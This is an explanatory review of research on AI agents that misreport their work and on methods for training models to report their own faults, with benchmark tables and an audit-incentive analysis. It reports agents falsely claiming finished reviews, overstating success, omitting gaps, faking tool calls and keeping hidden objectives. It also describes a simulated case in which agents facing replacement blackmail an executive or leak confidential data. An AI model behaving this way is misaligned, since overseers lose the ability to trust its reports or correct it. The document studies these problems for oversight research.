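| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
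| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs with unopened files. If only false statements are counted, Grok-4.6 ranks as by far the most honest model and Claude Opus 5 is in the lower half. When omissions are counted too, Opus 5 ranks first and Grok-4.6 falls to the middle.

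Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The difference comes mainly from how much the agents read, not from the false claims themselves. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But their readers at least knew that somebody still had to look at the remaining files.

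### What happens when agents delegate?

An agent can cover more files by handing some to subagents. To test the effect on reporting, the researchers had six Claude and GPT models repeat the jobs, 600 times with instructions to use subagents and 600 times with instructions not to. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

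When delegation was required, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports therefore fell from 46% of all runs to about 30%. A supervisor who requires delegation will get fewer misleading reports overall, but when a review is incomplete, the report is less likely to mention it. One possible reason is that the main agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

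These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. The method also relies on a trustworthy record of tool calls, but tool calls can be faked. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

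### What a report leaves out

OverclaimBench tests for one kind of omission, an unopened file. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much else agents leave out, using the CTXGAP method in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. Their agents worked on 37 software problems in four stages: investigating, writing a fix, testing it and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a model picked out facts from the full record, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks, and turned them into questions. It then tried to answer 4,799 of these questions from different sources, with half credit for partial answers.

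| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

The gap of about 41 points between the reports and the full record also appeared when the work succeeded. For the 30 problems that hidden tests confirmed were fixed, the gap was still 34.8 points after the last stage.

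In one case, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, noticed a risk in its change. With certain customised user accounts, someone who changed their password could get a server error on their other devices instead of being logged out. A reader could explain when this would happen from the full record, but not from the reports.

A report is supposed to be shorter than the record, so a score of 52.0% doesn't mean that agents hid half of what mattered. Drawing the questions from the record also favours details that a supervisor may not need. To check this, the researchers asked two models which questions in a sample were relevant to supervision. On the questions that both marked as relevant, the reports scored 55.3% and the full record 91.4%, a gap nearly as large as the overall gap. In a separate analysis, DeepSeek's model wrote, answered and graded the questions, and the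 gap was about 40 points.

Many of the facts counted as missing were in the reports, but with too little detail. Two people who examined a sample of them estimated that this accounted for 55% to 59% of the gap. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't say that the agent had written two test scripts or what each one did. When the researchers added only a mention of a fact to a report, the scores didn't improve. Adding the evidence behind the fact raised scores by 18.9 points compared with the mention alone.

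Better writing would help somewhat. On a subset of the questions, the original reports scored 67.2%, while reports of about the same length rewritten by a model that could see the full record scored 75.5%. Telling that model which kinds of facts to include made no detectable difference. A supervisor who wants a larger improvement probably has to accept longer reports, look at the record or ask questions.

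### Asking instead of waiting to be told

The agents in CTXGAP could answer almost every question, so they usually still had access to what their reports left out. But the questions came from a model that had read the full record. A supervisor who had read only the reports would have had no reason to ask about passwords and other devices.

A broad question may sometimes be enough to get an accurate report from an agent. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes several months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped before a large task was complete and then claimed to have finished. When he asked, "did you complete the full instructions?", they typically said at once that they hadn't. In another case, he asked a model for examples from a set of puzzles it had made, and it presented a neat sample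 without mentioning that the questions gave away part of the answer. When he asked whether it saw any issues, it immediately pointed out the problem.

Asking agents in advance to account for their work seems to work less well than asking afterward. The OverclaimBench prompts told agents to describe the scope of their review, but most of those that left a gap in the review still misled the reader. Greenblatt required the model to state that it had completed a thorough checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes said so when it hadn't. Asking in advance may work less well because the agent has to account for its work as part of finishing the job, whereas Greenblatt's later questions came after the model had stopped. But nobody has compared the two ways of asking on the same jobs.

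The comparison would be easy with OverclaimBench. After each misleading report, the researchers could ask the agent which files it had not opened and check its answer against the tool record. CTXGAP's results aren't conclusive here, because its questions were mostly about technical facts. An agent might answer those accurately and still not admit that it had skipped part of the job.

### False reports in everyday use

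Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 recorded sessions in which programmers used agents for ordinary work on public software projects. They used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which an agent did something the programmer objected to. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent gave an inaccurate account of its own work, for instance by saying a feature worked when it didn't.

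This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are false. It also excludes false reports that programmers didn't notice, which would include most well-hidden omissions. Among problems of any kind that the conversation showed were resolved, the agent corrected 3% unprompted and 91% after the programmer objected.

Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but they may not have become more common, because complaints of all kinds became less frequent per message. Some of the growth may reflect a move from code editors to command-line tools, where inaccurate reports make up a larger share of complaints (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in code editors). Within each type of tool, the increase was too small to rule out chance.

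In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated a rate that doesn't depend on complaints by checking 435 reports from a random sample of sessions against the agents' records. They found that 37.24% of the reports had at least one *unfaithful* claim, meaning one that the record contradicts or doesn't support. Some of these claims may have been true. A single unfaithful claim in a long report was enough for it to count, so the figure is also a poor measure of how serious the errors were.

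Yang and colleagues based their classification on a different sample, 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories with eleven subtypes.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
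| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence that could have had other causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said its fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares total slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. They leave out errors that nobody challenged or that the agent never admitted.

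Some agents that overstated their success had still done real work. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository had merged them correctly, and they passed 225 tests. Another agent tested an add-on with a simulated version of the program it was meant for, then told the user that it should now start normally. When the user tried it, it still froze. A supervisor who checks only that the tests passed would accept both reports.

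Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time, although half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. Users were dissatisfied in 40% of their messages, compared with 18% in other conversations.

Another model can find many of these claims if it has the record. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With instructions based on their classification, it found 87%, and 91% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The same researchers wrote the classification and labelled the reports, so the detector and the labels may share some errors.

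This kind of detector checks only what a report contains, so an agent can avoid an alarm by leaving things out. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage omissions. They suggest that evaluators also mark down reports so cautious that they leave out real progress. On OverclaimBench, a reward for avoiding false claims would favour reports like Grok-4.6's.

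### The developers' own figures

AI companies publish some of their own measurements in *system cards*, which describe a new model's test results. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40% of all runs and in about 75% of those with unopened files. The card and OverclaimBench can both be right, because they use different tasks and count different things, but the card's low rate doesn't carry over to long file reviews.

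Newer cards don't show steady improvement. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false, which is a different failing from making false reports unprompted. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. The three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

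Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such recognition influencing a concrete choice in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the recognition changes the model's behaviour. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, the rates in system cards will be lower than those in everyday use. OverclaimBench could have the same problem, although its prompts avoid sounding like a test.

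### Why do agents misreport their work?

Pushing models to be brief could lead an agent to skip files, but it doesn't explain why the agent would say it had read them. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favour long answers. Because long answers are expensive, developers then pushed models to be brief, and if they push too hard, the models do less than they were asked without saying so. When users complained in April 2026 that Claude Code had become lazy, Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

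Greenblatt thinks both arise because training has taught models *apparent-success-seeking*, a general tendency to make work look successful. Developers grade tasks that are hard to check on how good the results look. He describes the tendency as a collection of habits that earned reward in training, helped along by something like motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models have a plan to deceive. In Lang and colleagues' terms, this tendency would be deceptive inflation.

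Greenblatt bases this on patterns in his own work. The models tended to skip parts of a task that were difficult and where a failure wouldn't be obvious. They made excuses for stopping, such as time limits that didn't exist. After running a setup script that produced errors, one model told him the job was done. When he asked about it later, its reply showed that it had known about the failure. Greenblatt acknowledges that his tasks were unusually difficult and that he can't always tell a lack of honesty from a lack of ability. In April he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but he expected it to persist on work that is very hard to check.

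The most direct support for this explanation comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues report that the company traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also suggest that models could learn to make false reports even if graders never rewarded one. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, training couldn't distinguish a model that aims to finish the work from one that aims to say it has finished. The difference would appear only when the work became long or tedious.

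Some errors look more like carelessness. The agent that counted 14 pending tasks instead of 10 had little to gain from the mistake. In the proof-checking job, agents that approved a faulty proof often described the faulty step in its correct form, as if they had recalled a familiar argument instead of reading the one in the file. But simple carelessness should produce errors in both directions, so agents should sometimes say they skipped files they had read. Smyth and colleagues didn't look for such cases. If an agent opened all the files, they classified the run as complete without judging the report.

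An agent might also forget what it did because the record of a long job no longer fits in its *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once. This is unlikely to be the main cause on OverclaimBench, because the files for the billing audit take up only 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Claude Fable 5 still opened only 41 of the 100 files in one run and claimed to have read the full source. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window was full, but he suspects it had learned to finish before running out of space. Lost information is a more plausible explanation when an agent relies on subagents.

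Unclear instructions could excuse some omissions, but they can't excuse an agent that says it read every file when it didn't. A request to review a project doesn't always mean reading everything, so an agent that searches for likely problems might leave the files it skipped out of its report.

Tang and colleagues tried to identify the causes of the complaints from the conversations. They attributed 15.36% of all complaints to unclear instructions and 4.30% to lost context. They couldn't determine the cause of 48.17% of the inaccurate reports, since a conversation can show that a report was wrong without showing why.

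Greenblatt's explanation seems the most likely for the explicit false claims, because neither unclear instructions nor a full context window accounts for them well. Some experiments could test the alternatives. If an agent claims a complete review but can then list the unopened files without using any tools, it hasn't lost the information. If agents understate their work about as often as they overstate it, carelessness is the better explanation. If omissions disappear when the prompt asks for a list of unread files, the original instructions were probably unclear.

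Testing whether training causes the false claims would require a separate experiment. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same long jobs, grading one on its final report alone and the other on both its report and its tool record. If Greenblatt is right, the copy graded on its report alone should make more false claims, particularly on jobs where finishing the work takes much more effort than saying it is finished.

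## Can AI systems be trained to report their own faults?

If training can teach agents to report success they haven't achieved, it may also be able to teach them to report failure. Such reports could help even a supervisor who has the full record, because a system may have information about its conduct that its output doesn't show. For example, an agent that books an expensive flight can leave the same record whether it misjudged the options or had secret instructions to favour one airline.

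### Knowledge that the output doesn't show

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information in the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which secretly exploits fictional biases in reward models. One of these biases favours answers that give a country's population in brackets, which a reader who doesn't know about the biases would see only as an odd detail.

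Dietz and colleagues trained a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that can be switched on and off, to review the answer a model had just given. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, so training the adapter can't change the answers. To produce training examples, another model compared answers written under neutral instructions with answers written under instructions that encouraged a fault, such as flattery. This second model was told which answers were which, so it could write better-informed reviews than someone who saw only the answer.

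The best reviewer flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. Without the adapter, the model never reported exploiting a bias. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which the model was built from, flagged 46.1% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 98.3% of the others.

This comparison probably exaggerates the value of inside knowledge, because the ordinary copy had no training as a reviewer. The reviews themselves are better evidence. Many described the exact bias, which appeared in none of the reviewer's training examples, so that information must have come from the model under review. But this only shows that the model retains information about what its earlier training rewarded, not that it can recall why it wrote a particular sentence.

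### From small mistakes to hidden objectives

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tests whether a model trained to admit small mistakes will also reveal larger secrets. Its method, *self-report fine-tuning*, uses 385 school-level questions. Each appears twice in the training data, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to imitate these 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

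The researchers then gave the model four longer jobs with a hidden objective in its instructions and told it to keep the objective secret. While organising a day trip, for example, it had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In comparison runs, it had no hidden objective. Afterwards, they used a multiple-choice question to ask the model whether it had a hidden objective.

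The trained version of GPT-4.1 almost always admitted to a hidden objective, while the original never did. The trained version made false admissions in at most 1% of the comparison runs. The F1 score, which is 1 for a method that finds every case without a false alarm, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the job, compared with none for the original model. Opening with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials than opening with a multiple-choice question, and asking whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well than asking about hidden objectives.

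These results show that the model became more likely to disclose a secret, but not that it understood itself better, because the objective was written in its instructions. It also disclosed the objective whether or not it had carried it out, so an admission was evidence of what the model had been asked to do, but not necessarily of what it had done.

Some of the apparent honesty may also have been disobedience, because the instruction to keep the secret came from the system's operator. When a user's instructions conflicted with the operator's, the trained model followed the operator in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but wasn't the main cause. GPT-4.1 also disclosed unusually little to begin with, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details without any such training.

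Further experiments showed that the method depends on what the model believes. The researchers picked questions so hard that the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call that answer false made the effect on hidden objectives mostly disappear, while training it to call the answer true, as it presumably believed, brought much of the effect back. This is a problem for a supervisor who wants to train on real work, because if the supervisor marks a report as wrong over a fault the model never noticed, the model may learn to guess what a checker will find instead of reporting what it knows.

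A developer can avoid the side effects by leaving the working agent unchanged and asking a trained copy about the agent's transcripts. In the experiment, the copy detected hidden objectives almost as well but recovered fewer details, and a harmless cover story misled it more easily.

### Flagging misconduct as it happens

Questioning an AI agent after it finishes a job can't stop an irreversible action it has already taken. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to call a tool named report_scheming() while they were misbehaving.

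To produce training data, the researchers had agents work on a user's task and a hidden task in 45 simulated environments. A labeller who knew both tasks marked every step that served the hidden one, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool at each of these steps. This gave about 400 pairs of contrasting runs per model. Language models tend to continue familiar patterns, so the researchers hoped the agent would learn to flag its misconduct out of habit. The training isn't meant to make the agent honest or change its goals.

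They tested the agents in 15 other environments, which involved writing code, administering computers and doing office work. The runs were about twice as long as those in training. The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the hidden task without detection:

P(hidden task succeeds) × P(no detection, given success)

| Model | Undetected harmful runs before training | After training |
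|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The training left GPT-4.1's success at hidden tasks roughly unchanged, so the agent must have flagged about nine in ten of the harmful runs that succeeded.

The agents raised almost no false alarms on honest runs. A separate GPT-4.1 monitor missed more harmful runs than the agents did, even though it was allowed to flag 5% of honest runs. The difference in false alarms would matter in ordinary use, because most of such a monitor's alarms would be false if harmful runs were rare.

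The monitors also missed between 38% and 46% of the harmful runs that agents flagged themselves. The agents' own flags outperformed the monitors most when each harmful step looked normal, such as when an agent chose needlessly expensive flights. A monitor did as well or better when an agent downloaded malware.

The trained agents' scores on seven tests of general ability stayed closer to the original model's than the scores of agents trained with the alternative methods. One alternative taught GPT-4.1 to ignore harmful hidden instructions, but it also reduced the model's compliance with harmless ones from 97% to 4%.

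The agents in these tests were instructed to misbehave, but supervisors also have to worry about agents that misbehave without being told to. Lee and colleagues therefore put agents in charge of a simulated company's mailbox. The agents learned that an executive wanted to replace them, and they could stop him by blackmailing him, leaking confidential information or cancelling an emergency rescue. They had a general goal, to serve American interests, but no instruction to do any of this. The trained agents flagged misconduct here too, and undetected misconduct became rarer as the number of training pairs rose from 42 to 395. In one run, an agent forwarded confidential information to a competitor and reported itself for doing so. Although the scenario was designed to tempt the agents, it is stronger evidence than the hidden-task results because no instruction told the agents which of their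 actions were misconduct.

Flagging becomes less reliable when someone deliberately works against it, and it gives better protection in combination with outside monitoring than alone.

### How the designs differ

Lee and colleagues also describe *confessions*, an OpenAI method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to report on its answer afterwards. The reward for the report is independent of the reward for the answer. None of the methods penalizes the system for admitting a fault during training, but they avoid the penalty in different ways.

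| Design | When the report comes | What training encourages | Why an admission costs nothing in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report fine-tuning | After the job, when someone asks | Imitating true statements about its own answers | Nobody scores the job |
| Trained flagging | During the job, at each harmful step | Imitating runs that contain the flags | Nobody scores the job |
| Confessions | After the answer, on request | Honesty in the report | The model keeps its reward for the answer |
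| Split personality training | After the answer, from the adapter | Imitating well-informed reviews | The main model's parameters don't change |

Only a flag raised during the job can stop an action before it does damage, and nobody has to ask for it. But this relies on the model being in the habit of raising flags. A direct question puts more pressure on the model to be honest, and a supervisor can follow up if the answer is vague.

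Training after release may discourage a model from reporting its own faults. If a company stops every job in which the model reports a fault, and later trains the model on the jobs that finished, the new training data will contain few such reports.

### Faults the system doesn't recognise

A system can't report a fault it hasn't registered. Dietz and colleagues' reviewers did well on most kinds of misconduct they hadn't seen in training, but not on invented statistics. The researchers suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they misbehaved intentionally. Training systems to report their own faults would therefore do little to reveal the error when an agent approves a faulty proof because it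 misread a step.

A system that can accurately report what it did in one job may still be wrong about how it usually behaves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests and asked the models to predict the results. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many school and university subjects. The table shows how well different sources predicted a model's behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

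| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seemed to understand AI assistants in general reasonably well but to know little about their own peculiarities. When they worked from descriptions, they also estimated that their own rates of harmful behaviour were, on average, 15 percentage points lower than a typical AI agent's. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. Training four models on their own test results improved only the kinds of prediction they had practised.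 The training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

An agent can still say which files it has just read, because that information is in the record of the job. But a supervisor shouldn't be reassured when an agent says it would never skip a file.

Models can do better at describing traits that recent training gave them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters learned a set of randomly generated preferences and could then describe them fairly accurately, although nobody had trained it to report on itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained this ability directly in *Introspection Adapters*. They gave known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks, to hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single adapter that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour.

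They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have a troubling hidden behaviour and have been trained to deny it. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. On the model with the fictional biases, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but the model's responses never disclosed that it was trying to please a reward model. The adapter also produced many false reports. With it, 33.0% of responses from two models that were concealing their abilities reported the concealment, but so did 15.8% of responses from models that weren't concealing anything of the kind.

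Researchers had planted these behaviours deliberately, but developers more often need to know about unintended side effects, such as whether training a model on customer-service conversations has made it more willing to help with fraud. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how safely each responded to harmful requests compared with its base model. They then trained adapters to make such models report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither.

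For new models and familiar kinds of risk, the better adapter was right in 72.6% of cases with models based on Qwen3-14B, compared with 64.6% for always giving the answer most common in training. When the kind of risk was also new, the figures were 56.3% and 48.4%. For models based on Gemma3-12B, they were 51.9% and 51.0%, so the self-reports were hardly better than a fixed answer. Without an adapter, the models did much worse than that. A developer could use such reports to decide which models to test first, but not to replace the tests.

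### Were the test models really lying?

Most of these experiments use models that researchers instructed or trained to misbehave. A model trained to say that a failed test passed may know that the test failed and lie about it, but it may instead believe that the test passed, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Only the first case shows whether a method can make a model reveal what it is hiding.

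*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) concludes that many existing test models, including AuditBench's, can't be relied on to hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If an AuditBench model doesn't confess, the adapter may have failed, or the model may have had no hidden belief to confess. The paper also reports failures of introspection in Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Shenoy and colleagues and Dietz and colleagues relied on.

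The researchers built 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said, and tested four lie detectors. When a prompt told models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, the three detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a model that read the written reasoning, remained fairly accurate, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

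These are detectors, not trained self-reports, but the drop is a reason for caution about the self-report results. Li and colleagues used only objectives given in a prompt, as did Lee and colleagues in their 15 main tests. A model that acquired a hidden objective in training might be harder to expose.

### Does the habit survive later training?

Developers often continue to train a model after teaching it a safety habit, and this further training can undo the habit. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two versions of a model that had learned to avoid harmful actions in tests, then trained both on harmless, unrelated examples. One version lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the other, which had also been trained on documents about the principles behind the behaviour, lost up to 39%. The experiment did not test self-reporting,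 and the researchers ran it only once for each version.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied admissions of failure using a puzzle in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has to combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught the model to admit when its attempt had failed, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated this second stage 20 times with different random seeds.

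The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation was 3.9 times as large for admissions as for solutions. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and half the runs ended above the starting rate. A developer who ran the training once would therefore have had little idea how often the model would admit its failures, even after seeing its puzzle score.

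Admission rates ranged from 19% to 85% even when the researchers kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer divided up the calculation, which slightly changes rounding. The reward didn't depend on admissions, so it did nothing to preserve the habit. Use of a polite phrase with no fixed purpose also varied between runs. But when the researchers taught the model to use the phrase after one marker and omit it after another, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A flag with a definite trigger may therefore last better than a general tendency to admit failure, but showing this would take the same kind of repeated training.

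The instability also appeared in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, although the larger models' puzzle scores varied more too. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models didn't show such a large spread, so the instability isn't inevitable.

Feng and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the standard deviation of admissions from 28 to 9 percentage points, and false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures. The smaller model solved somewhat fewer puzzles as a result, while the larger one solved slightly more. Rewarding admissions directly can also strengthen or restore the habit of admitting failure, but only while the model still makes some admissions, because reinforcement learning can't reward a report that never appears.

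## When does checking make honest reporting pay?

An agent that skipped part of a job can admit it or claim to have finished. Which report earns more depends on how often somebody checks and on the penalty when a check exposes a false claim.

Suppose the agent gains V if the supervisor believes a false report and loses L if a check exposes it. If d is the probability of detection, a false report earns on average

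(1 − d)V − dL

An honest report that the job is unfinished earns 0. The false report therefore stops paying when

d ≥ V / (V + L)

With V = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 20%. Auditing 20% of reports is enough only if an audit always exposes a false report. If an audit exposes a false report only half the time, the supervisor has to audit 40%.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, add the cost of producing each report. If an honest report costs C_h and a false one C_f, the condition becomes

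d ≥ (V + C_h − C_f) / (V + L)

The published formula swaps the two costs, but this version follows from the paper's definitions of the payoffs. Honest reporting may well take more effort, for instance because the agent has to work out which files it missed. If that effort lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to 30%. A penalty for admitting unfinished work also raises the threshold, to 40% if the honest report loses 1 instead of earning 0.

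### Reports that nobody can check

A larger penalty can make up for rarer detection, but no penalty is large enough if the chance of detection is zero. With V = 1, a 5% chance of detection requires a penalty of 19, and a 1% chance requires 99.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves this for companies that insure their AI agents. A company could name a reliable model in the contract and then use a worse one. In Chen's version, a company caught by its insurer keeps its gain but pays a penalty, so the smallest penalty that deters it is the gain divided by the probability of detection. With a gain of 1 and a 20% chance of detection, that penalty is 5, which equals the forgone gain of 1 plus the loss of 4 in the first example. If the probability of detection is zero, no penalty deters the company, because the expected penalty is always zero and the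 company keeps its gain.

Chen lists three remaining options: improve the check, stop accepting the claim, or live with some false reports. The second option is often practical when supervising AI agents. For example, a supervisor can give credit for a list of opened files, which the tool record can confirm, but not for a statement that the agent considered every risk.

### Agents that calculate and agents that learn

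The condition describes an agent that compares two averages and picks the higher one. A model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to do this calculation. It tries both kinds of report over many runs, and training reinforces the higher-reward kind. The condition therefore predicts which kind will become more common, provided that audit results are included in the training reward.

The analogy is weaker after a model is released, because its parameters usually stay fixed and failing an audit has no effect on it unless the developer later trains on the result. Telling the model about audits changes its behaviour only if it has learned to respond to such warnings.

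Rare, heavy penalties also work less well on a learner than on an agent that calculates expected reward. Suppose a false report gets a reward of 1 if undetected and a penalty of 99 if detected, and the chance of detection is 1%. The average reward is zero, so the calculating agent would be indifferent. But there is a 37% chance that 100 false reports all escape detection, and training on those 100 reports would strongly favour lying. Frequent checks with moderate penalties should give a more reliable training signal.

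Bańka and Chudziak tested how a model responds to incentives without any training. One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed deals and stated, among other things, the purpose of each deal and whether its risk was within the limit. Another copy played a risk manager who approved or rejected the deals and audited 30% of them, comparing the trader's claims with the truth.

| Gain V | Loss L | Detection needed to deter lying | Audit failure rate | Approved deals that broke the rules |
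|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

With audits at 30%, a trader with something to hide that acted only on the payoffs would have lied in the first two rows and told the truth in the last. The actual trader barely responded to the change in payoffs, so its behavior is poor evidence for Bańka and Chudziak's claim that the audits deterred deception. The drop in the failure rate from 20% to 17% may be chance, because another part of the study, apparently with the same settings as the middle row, had a failure rate of 26%.

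### What should an admission cost?

Law enforcement faces a similar problem when offenders can report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts from a system without self-reports. Each person can commit a harmful act for some private benefit. The authority examines each person with probability p and fines the offenders it finds an amount s, so a person commits the act if the benefit is at least the expected fine, ps. With p = 0.2 and s = 4, the expected fine is 0.8.

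Now the authority lets offenders report themselves, pay a charge r and avoid examination. Offenders keep the benefit of the act either way, so they report whenever r is at most ps. With a charge just under 0.8, every offender reports. They still pay almost 0.8 for the act, so almost the same people are deterred as before.

The authority also saves money, because it now has to examine only people who report nothing. If 300 of 1,000 people commit the act, examinations fall from 200 to 140.

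| Charge for an admitted act | Offender's better choice | Acts deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report | None |
| 0.5 | Report | Those with a benefit below 0.5 |
| 0.79 | Report | Those with a benefit below 0.79 |
| 4 | Stay silent | Those with a benefit below 0.8 |

Raising the charge from 0.79 to 4 deters almost nobody else. Offenders simply stop reporting and take their chances with the examination.

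The last row describes a developer who penalises admitted faults as heavily as discovered ones. Training will then teach the model to hide its faults, and will discourage the faults no more than audits alone would. Methods for training self-reports never penalise an admission, which corresponds to the first row. The model then has no reason to hide a fault, but training will make the fault more common if it earns reward. To prevent this, the developer must either discourage the fault in some other way or penalise admissions by less than the expected penalty for silence.

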